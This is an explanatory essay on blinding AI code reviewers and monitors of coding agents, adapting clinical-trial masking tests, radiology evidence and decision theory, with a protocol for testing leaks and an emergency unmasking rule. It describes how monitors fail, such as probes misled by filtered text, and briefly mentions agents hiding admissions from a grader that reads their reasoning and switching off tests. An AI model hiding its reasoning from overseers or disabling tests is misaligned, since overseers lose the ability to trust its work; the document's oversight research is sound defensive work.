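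Since 2001, the CONSORT rules for reporting trials had asked researchers to report how they assessed the success of blinding. The *CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Schulz, Altman and Moher, 2010) dropped this request, citing a lack of evidence for the practice and doubts that any such assessment could be valid. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* does not restore it. It repeats that people often know how a patient has fared by the time they guess the treatment, but asks researchers who do run the test to report it in full, with its limitations.

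Webster and colleagues reply that the doctors' hunches would be worth knowing about even if they were wrong, because beliefs could have biased the results only if they differed between the arms. This is right about beliefs that form before the assessment. A belief that forms because the patient has already recovered can't have biased the record of that recovery, though it may affect later records. Webster and colleagues accept that an effective treatment can unblind a trial without making it unreliable. They recommend asking people why they guessed as they did, since "my mouth is dry" and "I feel better" point to different causes.

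A recent experiment gives some support to both sides. In *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, Lensen, Afroz and colleagues (2026) studied 278 women in two fertility trials. Half had a procedure that scrapes the lining of the womb, and half had a sham. The researchers randomly assigned the women to guess which one they had received either soon after the procedure or about three months later, when they knew whether they were pregnant.

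There was no evidence that scratching affected the chance of pregnancy. Yet among the women who guessed late, 14 of the 17 who were pregnant thought they had been scratched, compared with 44 of the 119 who were not. This is the effect that worried Sackett, but the mask had failed long before anyone knew the outcome. The early guesses gave Bang indices of 0.60 in the scratching arm and 0.19 in the sham arm, probably in large part because scratching hurt more (an average pain score of 4.5 out of 10, against 1.4). A test run only at the end would have mixed the effect of pain with the effect of knowing the outcome.

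Although the mask failed, Lensen and colleagues found no significant difference between the arms in when the women had intercourse or in departures from the trial's rules. A guess test can detect a leak, but finding out whether the leak had any effect requires other evidence.

The timing of the question therefore matters. Petroff and colleagues recommend asking after any leak has had time to appear but before the treatment has had time to work. That window may not exist for a drug whose side effects and benefits appear at the same time. Researchers can also test the mask before the trial begins, as the makers of the orange-flavoured vitamin tablets did with their 30 tasters. The tasters had no colds, so recovery could not influence their guesses.

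### Three tests for an AI reviewer

A team can run the equivalent of that tasting on every patch. One session of the reviewing model reads the masked patch and guesses its author, and a separate session reads the same patch and gives a verdict, so neither answer can influence the other. If one session did both, guessing first would draw the reviewer's attention to authorship, and guessing second would let the verdict influence the guess.

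Separate sessions don't entirely remove Sackett's problem, because the model making the guess can still recognize a good patch and identify it as its own for that reason, as models did in the study by St. Amand and colleagues. The team can reduce this effect by comparing guesses only among patches of similar quality, such as those that pass every test. It can also ask the model for its reasons, as Webster and colleagues suggest, but the stated reasons may not be the real ones.

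Another weakness of the guess test is that a language model may decline to guess out of habit. The wording of the question could then determine the result, as with the patients at the two heart centres. Making the model choose between named options avoids this, as does recording the probability it gives to each option.

A second approach uses a classifier, a program that learns to sort items into categories, instead of the reviewer. The team trains it on masked patches labelled with their real authors, then tests it on masked patches it has not seen. If it identifies the authors better than chance, the masked patches still contain information about who wrote them. If the team can see which features the classifier relies on, those features may also help locate the leak.

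The team needs a paired test to find out whether the leak affects verdicts, because neither of these tests measures that. In a paired test, the reviewer judges the same patch under a neutral label, the real author's name and another author's name.

| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Guess in a separate session | Whether the reviewer can name the author | Cues that affect the reviewer but that it can't or won't report |
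| Classifier | Whether the file contains information about the author | Cues that the classifier is too weak to find |
| Verdicts under different names | Whether a stated name changes the verdict | The effect of style, which is the same in every version |

These results can easily differ. A classifier could often identify the story selections that Chae and colleagues studied, yet the models showed no clear average preference for their own. Conversely, a reviewer could respond to an author's style without mentioning it and still guess the author's name no better than chance. The judges in the study by Gupta and colleagues may have responded to stated consequences without mentioning them.

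The formula from the heart trial combines the results of the guess test and the paired test to estimate how much bias a leak adds. Suppose a reviewer correctly guesses the author of 55% of each agent's patches. It then guesses "agent A" for 55% of A's patches and 45% of B's, a difference of 10 points. If A's name raises the approval rate by 6 points compared with B's, the leak adds about 0.10 × 6, or 0.6 points, to A's apparent advantage. This estimate includes only bias caused by the reviewer's belief about who wrote the patch. It would have missed nearly all of the self-preference in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, because adding names did not increase that preference.

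The team can test for the effect of style by rewriting a patch so that it looks different but behaves the same, though rewriting carries its own risks. It can also plant the same fault in patches by both agents and compare how often the masked reviewer catches it. If the reviewer misses the fault more often in one agent's code, something in that code is influencing the reviewer, though the reason may be that the code is harder to read rather than favouritism.

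### A protocol

No published standard exists for testing an AI overseer's mask. The procedure below tests the mask of a reviewer that compares patches from two coding agents, A and B, without being told which agent wrote each patch.

1. Set the limits. Before collecting any data, the team decides how large a leak it can accept. It might allow a guessing accuracy of up to 55% and a net change of up to 3 points in the approval rate when a name appears.
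2. Collect the patches. Both agents fix the same 400 bugs, which gives 800 patches. Using the same bugs prevents the task from revealing the author. Equal numbers make the chance level 50%. If A had written 70% of the patches, a model that always answered "A" would be right 70% of the time without having recognised anything.
3. Mask them all in the same way. Any label that replaces a name should differ from patch to patch. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* warns that if every patient in an arm has the same code, revealing one patient's treatment can reveal everyone's. Labelling all of A's patches "Model 1" would create the same risk for a reviewer that reads several files.
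4. Ask for guesses. Each patch goes to a new session of the reviewing model, which must choose between the two names and state its confidence. The order of the names should vary at random, in case the model tends to pick the first.
5. Train the classifier. It should never see a bug in training that appears in its test, or it may recognise the bug instead of the author. The team can divide the bugs into five groups and train five times, leaving out a different group each time, so that every patch serves once as a test.
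6. Compare the verdicts. The reviewer judges each patch under the neutral label, A's name and B's name, in separate sessions. The team counts how many verdicts change in each direction.
7. Run the controls described below, and report the counts with confidence intervals.

The limits determine how many patches the team needs. With 800 independent guesses, a test at the usual 5% significance level has about an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 55%. About 200 are enough to detect 60%, which corresponds to a Bang index of 0.2, the conventional limit in trials. If a name turns 6% of verdicts in one direction and 3% in the other, the same 800 patches give about an 80% chance of detecting the net shift of 3 percentage points. Two patches for the same bug are not fully independent, so the team should calculate its intervals by resampling whole bugs, and may need to include more bugs.

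The tests need controls because a broken test can make a bad mask look good. If the team leaves the names in a batch of files, guesses about that batch should almost always be right. If they aren't, there is a problem with the question or the software. The team can also send half of A's patches through the system as if B had written them. If a test can distinguish these from A's other patches, the masking process itself is leaking information, such as through a file date or a folder name.

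The verdict test needs a control for ordinary inconsistency, which the team can measure by submitting the same file twice. It also needs a placebo, such as a ticket number about as long as the author's name, to show whether any extra line of text would have changed the verdict.

The team should repeat the whole test whenever it updates the reviewer, the masker or either coding agent. A new reviewer may recognise styles that the old one could not, and a new agent may have habits that the masker was not designed to remove. Reusing some patches makes the results comparable over time, but each test also needs new patches from the current agents. Even if nothing has changed, about one test in 20 will produce a false alarm at the usual significance level, so the team should test a second batch of patches after a surprising result before redesigning the mask.

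### How much a passed test rules out

Suppose the reviewer guesses the author correctly for exactly 400 of the 800 patches. The 95% confidence interval runs from 46.5% to 53.5%, so the result doesn't rule out a small leak. With 25 correct guesses on 50 patches, the interval would run from about 36% to 64%. A test that small could easily miss a leak as large as the one in the heart trial, where 57% of the definite guesses were right.

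The same applies to a search for names that the masker missed. If a person reads 300 masked files and finds no names, as many as 1% of all masked files could still contain one.

Average accuracy can also hide a leak that is complete but rare. If one patch in 100 contains a comment that identifies its author beyond doubt, and the reviewer guesses at random on the other 99, its overall accuracy will be 50.5%. No test of a practical size could distinguish that from chance. The team is more likely to find such patches by checking the reviewer's most confident guesses. If nearly all of those are correct, someone should read the files to find out why.

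## Weighing the bias removed against the information lost

Even a mask that passes every test can make an overseer worse, because the hidden fact may have been useful. Rohan Anand and colleagues warn trialists that blinding can make a study needlessly complex, or change it so much that it no longer answers the clinical question. A team therefore has to compare the bias a mask removes with the information it takes away.

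### Why an ideal reasoner would refuse a mask

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free evidence never lowers the expected payoff of a rational decision-maker. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces similar arguments to two earlier works, an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

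Suppose that a reviewer can choose between several acts, such as approving or rejecting a patch, and could first learn one of several findings, such as which agent wrote it. Good proved that:

average over findings of (payoff of the best act for each finding) ≥ payoff of the best single act chosen in advance

A reviewer that learns the finding can still make the same choice it would have made otherwise, so on average it can't do worse. On average it does better if at least one possible finding would change its choice. The theorem is about expected payoffs, so a true finding can still mislead the reviewer in a particular case.

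Suppose a reviewer gains 1 point for approving a sound patch, loses 2 for approving a faulty one, and gets nothing for a rejection. These payoffs come from a bet on a horse race in Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information*. Agents A and B write equal numbers of patches, and 75% of A's and 25% of B's are sound. Without the author's name, the reviewer knows only that half of all patches are sound. Approving a patch would then gain 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 points on average, so the reviewer rejects everything and scores 0. With the name, the reviewer approves A's patches, for an average gain of 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 points each, and rejects B's. Knowing the name therefore raises the reviewer's average score by 0.125 points per patch.

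Now suppose that only 60% of A's patches are sound, but the reviewer still believes 75% are because of A's reputation. It approves A's patches and loses 0.2 points on each, so hiding the name would save 0.1 points per patch. Good's proof assumes that the decision-maker is certain to weigh evidence correctly. Neth shows that people who aren't certain they will do so can rationally refuse free information, even if they would in fact have weighed it correctly. Any team that designs a mask is also deciding what someone else should learn, and Neth notes that the argument fails in that case, as Good himself pointed out in 1974.

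The proof also assumes that the reviewer can ignore what it learns. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) examines cautious decision-makers who consider a range of probabilities and judge each option by its worst case. Free information can harm them if they have to act on it, but not if they can ignore it. Language models often can't ignore a fact, as Christian and Mazor found when they told models to disregard race and gender.

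Acquiring information can also leave people worse off because of how others respond, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in a 1971 result cited in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025). For example, a coding agent may learn to leave admissions out of its reasoning because a grader reads that reasoning.

Finally, the review may have a narrower purpose than judging the quality of the patch. If the purpose is to compare two agents, for example, their reputations should not count. If a team can't point to misweighing, adaptation or a narrower purpose, it should show the overseer the fact.

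### Reading scans with and without the patient's history

Radiologists have debated since the 1960s whether to look at a patient's history before interpreting a scan. A history of chest pain may help them notice a faint shadow on the lung, or make them see one that isn't there.

*Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) reviewed 16 articles in which the same readers interpreted the same tests with and without clinical information. The information improved accuracy overall and never significantly reduced it. The benefit was smaller in the ten articles that used real clinical information than in the six that used plausible invented information, so the invented information may have been more helpful than what doctors usually receive.

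Later reviews agree in the main. Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?* describes a review by Yapp and colleagues of 22 studies, of which 15 found better performance with a history, six found no significant change and one found worse performance. Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, reviewed 20 studies, including these:

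| Images | Information added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 X-rays of injured limbs | Exact site of the symptoms | Accuracy rose from 72.3% to 80.3% |
| 109 X-rays of various kinds | Imaging request and patient's chart | AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.84 |
| Chest X-rays with subtle abnormalities | A history that suggested the abnormality | Detection rose from 38% to 84% |
| 247 chest X-rays | General clinical history | No significant change |

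In the study with the largest gain in the table, readers also reported nine abnormalities that did not exist, all of which the history had suggested. In another study, the imaging request contained incorrect information in five cases, and seeing it made three of the reports less accurate. Littlefair, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, in *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, found that radiologists who expected more disease were more likely to report it where there was none. Castillo and colleagues, however, consider the expectations in that experiment extreme.

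Many of these comparisons may also overstate the benefit. Irwig, Macaskill and colleagues (2006), in *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy*, point out that giving readers the history can seem to improve a test when it does the opposite. The doctor who receives the report usually knows the history already, so the report's value depends on how accurate the two are together. A reader who let the history influence the report may have made that combination less accurate.

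For example, suppose a patient's history triples the odds of a disease and the scan alone would quadruple them. If the odds start at 1 to 12, the two together make them even, or 50%. If the radiologist has already allowed for the history and the doctor unknowingly allows for it again, the odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. A team could likewise count an agent's unreliability twice if its reviewer marks down the agent's patches and its software then requires a higher score from that agent.

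When readers get the information also matters. In one experiment covered by Castillo and colleagues, nine readers examined 64 X-rays of children. Their accuracy score was 0.675 without a history, 0.745 if the history came before they looked, and 0.693 if it came afterwards. The late history brought no significant improvement. Having the history seems to have helped mainly by directing the search, and staged disclosure gives up that benefit by holding it back until after the first look. This drawback did not appear in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues. A model may lose less than a radiologist because it can easily reread a whole patch after getting the new fact, if the team asks it to.

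This evidence is of moderate quality. The studies that Castillo and colleagues included scored a median of 4 out of 9 on a checklist for bias, and some are more than 40 years old. *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* found that experienced radiologists benefited less from a history than residents did, though only one resident and two experienced readers took part. AuntMinnie's *Inadequate history may not affect emergency radiology reads* describes a study in which poor histories were not linked to more errors. But doctors may write longer histories for harder cases, which would hide any benefit.

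On balance, the medical evidence favours showing a reader information that helps to locate a problem. A history of wrist pain helps a radiologist decide where to look, and a bug report can do the same for a code reviewer. The code author's name can at most help the reviewer decide how suspicious to be.

### Committees that watch a trial for harm

While a trial is running, somebody has to check whether the treatment is hurting people. Larger trials often give this job to a data monitoring committee, a group of experts who regularly review the results so far and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial. According to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials FDA Draft Guidance Released* (2024), US regulations require such a committee for only one category of research, but many other trials have one.

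Some committees have been masked, so they compare "arm A" with "arm B" without knowing which one received the new drug. This should stop members who believe in the drug from explaining away its harms. Critics have objected since the 1990s that masking makes these committees look impartial but harms their work, because it requires guarded discussion that is incompatible with informed monitoring.

The objection is strong because the right decision depends on which arm is which. Suppose 12 patients have died in arm A and five in arm B. If arm A received the new drug, the committee may have to stop the trial quickly to protect patients. If arm A received the placebo, the drug may be saving lives, and the committee might want firmer evidence before ending a trial that could change medical practice. The numbers are the same in both cases, so a masked committee can't tell which decision it faces.

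The committee could start with coded arms and break the code once a worrying difference appears. That would protect its early discussions, but members may already have guessed the treatment from its side effects and would then be acting on an unchecked guess. A small rise in deaths might also look worrying only to someone who knows that it occurred on the new drug, so the committee could wait too long to break the code.

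The FDA agrees with the critics. Its 2024 draft guidance, quoted in King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*, advises that a committee should see comparative results on both safety and effectiveness, since it has to judge harms in the light of benefits. The draft would replace guidance from 2006, but it is not final or in effect, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*.

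Limiting who else learns what the committee knows protects the trial. King & Spalding describe the committee as generally the only group with access to unblinded data on both safety and effectiveness during the trial. However, *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (2012) reports that arrangements for keeping interim results confidential differ substantially between types of trial and between funders.

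Outcome assessors and monitoring committees need different information because assessors produce a measurement and committees decide what to do about a risk. An AI judge that compares two coding agents resembles an assessor. A monitor that can halt an agent is more like a committee, and usually needs to know what the agent has done before.

### What AI monitors lose

An AI monitor that lacks information may treat everything as suspect. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) studied monitors that approve or reject an agent's planned actions. In one set of tasks, the agent worked for an online shop, doing things like looking up an order or exchanging an item.

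The researchers built pairs of plans that differed only in the last action, which was correct in one and wrong in the other. The wrong action might exchange an item for one the customer had not requested. Each monitor judged each plan several times, reading between one and eight actions at once. When a monitor read only the last action, the earlier ones had already run and it could see their results. When it read eight, none had run, so it couldn't see what the lookups would return.

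These are the results for the main monitor, Llama 3.3 70B:

| Actions read at once | Wrong plans rejected | Correct plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| 8, with the missing results restored | about 78% | 29.0% |

When the monitor read eight actions at once, it almost stopped distinguishing wrong plans from correct ones. A team that counted only the wrong plans would conclude that the monitor had improved. Newer models had the same problem. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 3% of correct shop plans when it read one action at a time, and all of them when it read eight at once.

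Adding the missing results back restored most of the monitor's judgement. As a placebo, Han and colleagues added meaningless text to the eight-action plans, and the monitor still rejected 96.8% of the correct ones. The missing content, rather than the length of the prompt, was therefore a major cause of the false alarms. Filling in the missing results with a model's predictions barely helped with the eight-action plans.

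The shop tasks included only 31 correct plans, so small differences between these percentages mean little. In a second set of tasks, with programs that operate several apps, restoring the results removed only 38% of the rise in false alarms. These tasks had fewer results to restore, and Han and colleagues could not explain the rest of the rise. The results were missing because the actions had not yet run, not because anyone had hidden them to prevent bias. A mask that removed them would presumably have the same effect.

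Removing words from a monitor's input can also cause a different kind of failure. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses little compute and checks a model's internal activity, rather than its text, for signs of trouble. *The Illusion of Intent* tested probes that detect malicious requests. Their AUROC was a perfect 1.0 with the text intact, but fell below 0.10 when the words that most strongly predicted malice were removed.

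That is far worse than guessing, because the probes now rated a harmless request as more suspicious than a malicious one more than nine times out of ten. Filtering had both removed a clue and misled them. The paper's explanation is that the probes had learned to count telling words rather than recognise intent. If so, unfiltered text had made them look better than they were. A team that filters what a monitor reads therefore has to test the monitor on filtered text, and may have to retrain it.

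### When masking pays

A simple model makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose that a reviewer scores patches out of 10, and the team knows the true quality of some of them. The reviewer's errors have two parts. The bias, b, is the average amount by which it scores an agent's patches too high or too low. The variance measures how widely its errors scatter around that average. Together they give:

average squared error = variance + b²

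Without the author's name, the reviewer has no bias and a variance of 4.00, which means that its errors are typically about 2 points. The name carries some real information, so showing it reduces the variance to 3.24, or errors of about 1.8 points, but it also introduces the bias. For a single verdict, masking pays if:

3.24 + b² > 4.00

b² > 0.76

b > 0.87

If the name shifts scores by half a point, the reviewer is more accurate with the name than without it, despite the bias.

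The answer changes when the team averages the scores of 100 patches by the same agent. Independent errors mostly cancel out, so the variance of the average is a hundredth of the variance of one score. The bias affects every patch in the same direction and does not shrink at all:

0.0324 + b² > 0.0400

b > 0.087

Masking is now worthwhile even if the bias is only one tenth as large. Perhaps the same reviewer should see the author's name when it decides whether a single patch can go live, but not when its scores go into a benchmark.

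If the team compares two agents with 100 patches each, both averages contribute random error, so the limit rises to 0.12 points and applies to the difference between the two biases. In Popov's second study, the filename shifted Gemini 4 Argon's marks by 0.16 points. If Argon's errors had the variances in this example, that shift would be negligible in a single verdict but large enough to justify masking in the comparison.

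These limits assume a perfect mask. Suppose that the reviewer can still sense the author's style, and that this leak carries half the bias but none of the useful information. The masked reviewer then has an average squared error of 4.00 + (b/2)², so masking one verdict pays if:

3.24 + b² > 4.00 + 0.25b²

b > 1.01

For the average of 100 patches, the limit is 0.101. This limit and the one for a single verdict are only about 15% higher than with a perfect mask, because halving a bias removes three quarters of its square. But if the leak carries 90% of the bias, the limits rise to 2.0 points for one verdict and 0.2 for the average, more than twice those for a perfect mask. A team should therefore not give up on a mask merely because it leaks, though it may have to if nearly all the bias gets through.

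To use the model, the team has to estimate b and both variances from patches of known quality, such as ones experts have scored. A paired test with different names is not enough, because part of the change it measures may be justified if one agent writes better code.

The model treats scores that are too high and too low as equally bad, but approving a dangerous patch usually does far more harm than delaying a good one. For live reviews, the team should count missed faults and false alarms separately and weight each by the harm it does. The model also assumes that errors on different patches are independent. If a withheld fact would correct a mistake that the reviewer makes on every patch, such as misunderstanding one of the project's rules, the benefit of showing it doesn't shrink with averaging, and the lower limit no longer applies.

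### Deciding input by input

For the code reviewer, the evidence suggests these defaults:

| Input | Default | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report and rules | Show | Remove any names or consequences they mention |
| Patch and command log | Show | Remove names if the team is comparing agents |
| Agent's reasoning | Reveal late | If the score is used for training, show it only to a separate monitor |
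| Test results or reference answer | Reveal late | Show at once if only the final result matters |
| Authorship | Hide, and give the agent's record to a second overseer | Keep the record out of a comparison between agents |
| Earlier verdicts | Hide | Reveal late if the earlier reviewer had evidence that this one lacks |
| Use of the verdict | Hide | Tell a monitor what blocking an action would do, if that could itself cause harm |

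The reviewer should see the bug report before reading the patch, because it helps them decide where to look, as a patient's history helps a radiologist. Test results can help in the same way, but a reviewer who sees them may be tempted to stop looking. If the reviewer learns of a failed test only after giving a first verdict, the team should have them read the patch again, since a radiologist who hears the history afterwards gains little without re-examining the image.

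The hardest decision is whether to show the reviewer who wrote a patch, because an agent's record can be useful even if its name biases the reviewer. Suppose one agent has switched off tests in the past. The team can ask the reviewer to check every patch, whoever wrote it, for tests that no longer run. This gives the reviewer most of the useful part of the record without biasing it against everything else the agent writes.

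The second overseer can be a simple program. It takes the masked reviewer's verdict, looks up the author's record, and sends patches from agents with a bad record to a person for another review. The record then counts only once, which avoids the double counting that worried Irwig and colleagues, and the record can't influence how the masked reviewer reads the code.

Masks that each seem harmless may together remove too much information. Before relying on them, the team should compare the masked reviewer with one that sees everything, using both sound patches and patches with planted faults. The results from Han and colleagues show why the team should also count how many sound patches each reviewer rejects. If the masked reviewer catches more faults only because it rejects more of everything, the team has hidden information the reviewer needs.

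### Breaking the mask in an emergency

Blinded trials generally let a doctor find out what one patient is taking if the patient's emergency care depends on it. A team that hides information from an AI reviewer needs a similar rule for revealing it, and should write that rule before anything goes wrong.

Suppose that the masked reviewer finds a patch that sends users' passwords to an unknown server. The team could follow these steps:

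1. Contain the danger. Block the patch immediately, which doesn't require knowing who wrote it.
2. Ask whether the hidden fact could change what happens next. Here it could, because the same agent may have written other patches that are already live. If nothing would change, the mask stays in place.
3. Let one authorised person, who takes no part in the reviews, open the masking log and look up the author of that patch.
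4. Use the fact only to deal with the emergency. That person can suspend the agent and have its other patches checked, while the reviewer continues to work without the name.
5. Record who broke the mask, when, why, and what they learned.

If the reviewer is unavoidably exposed to the name, a new session should take over its remaining work.

The patch should stay in any comparison between agents, with the verdict the reviewer gave before anyone unblinded it. Removing it would raise the average of the agent that wrote it by deleting that agent's worst piece of work, even though removal might seem cautious.

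The team should also count how often it uses the rule. If people have to look up the author every week, they routinely need that fact to keep the website safe, and hiding it by default is probably wrong.
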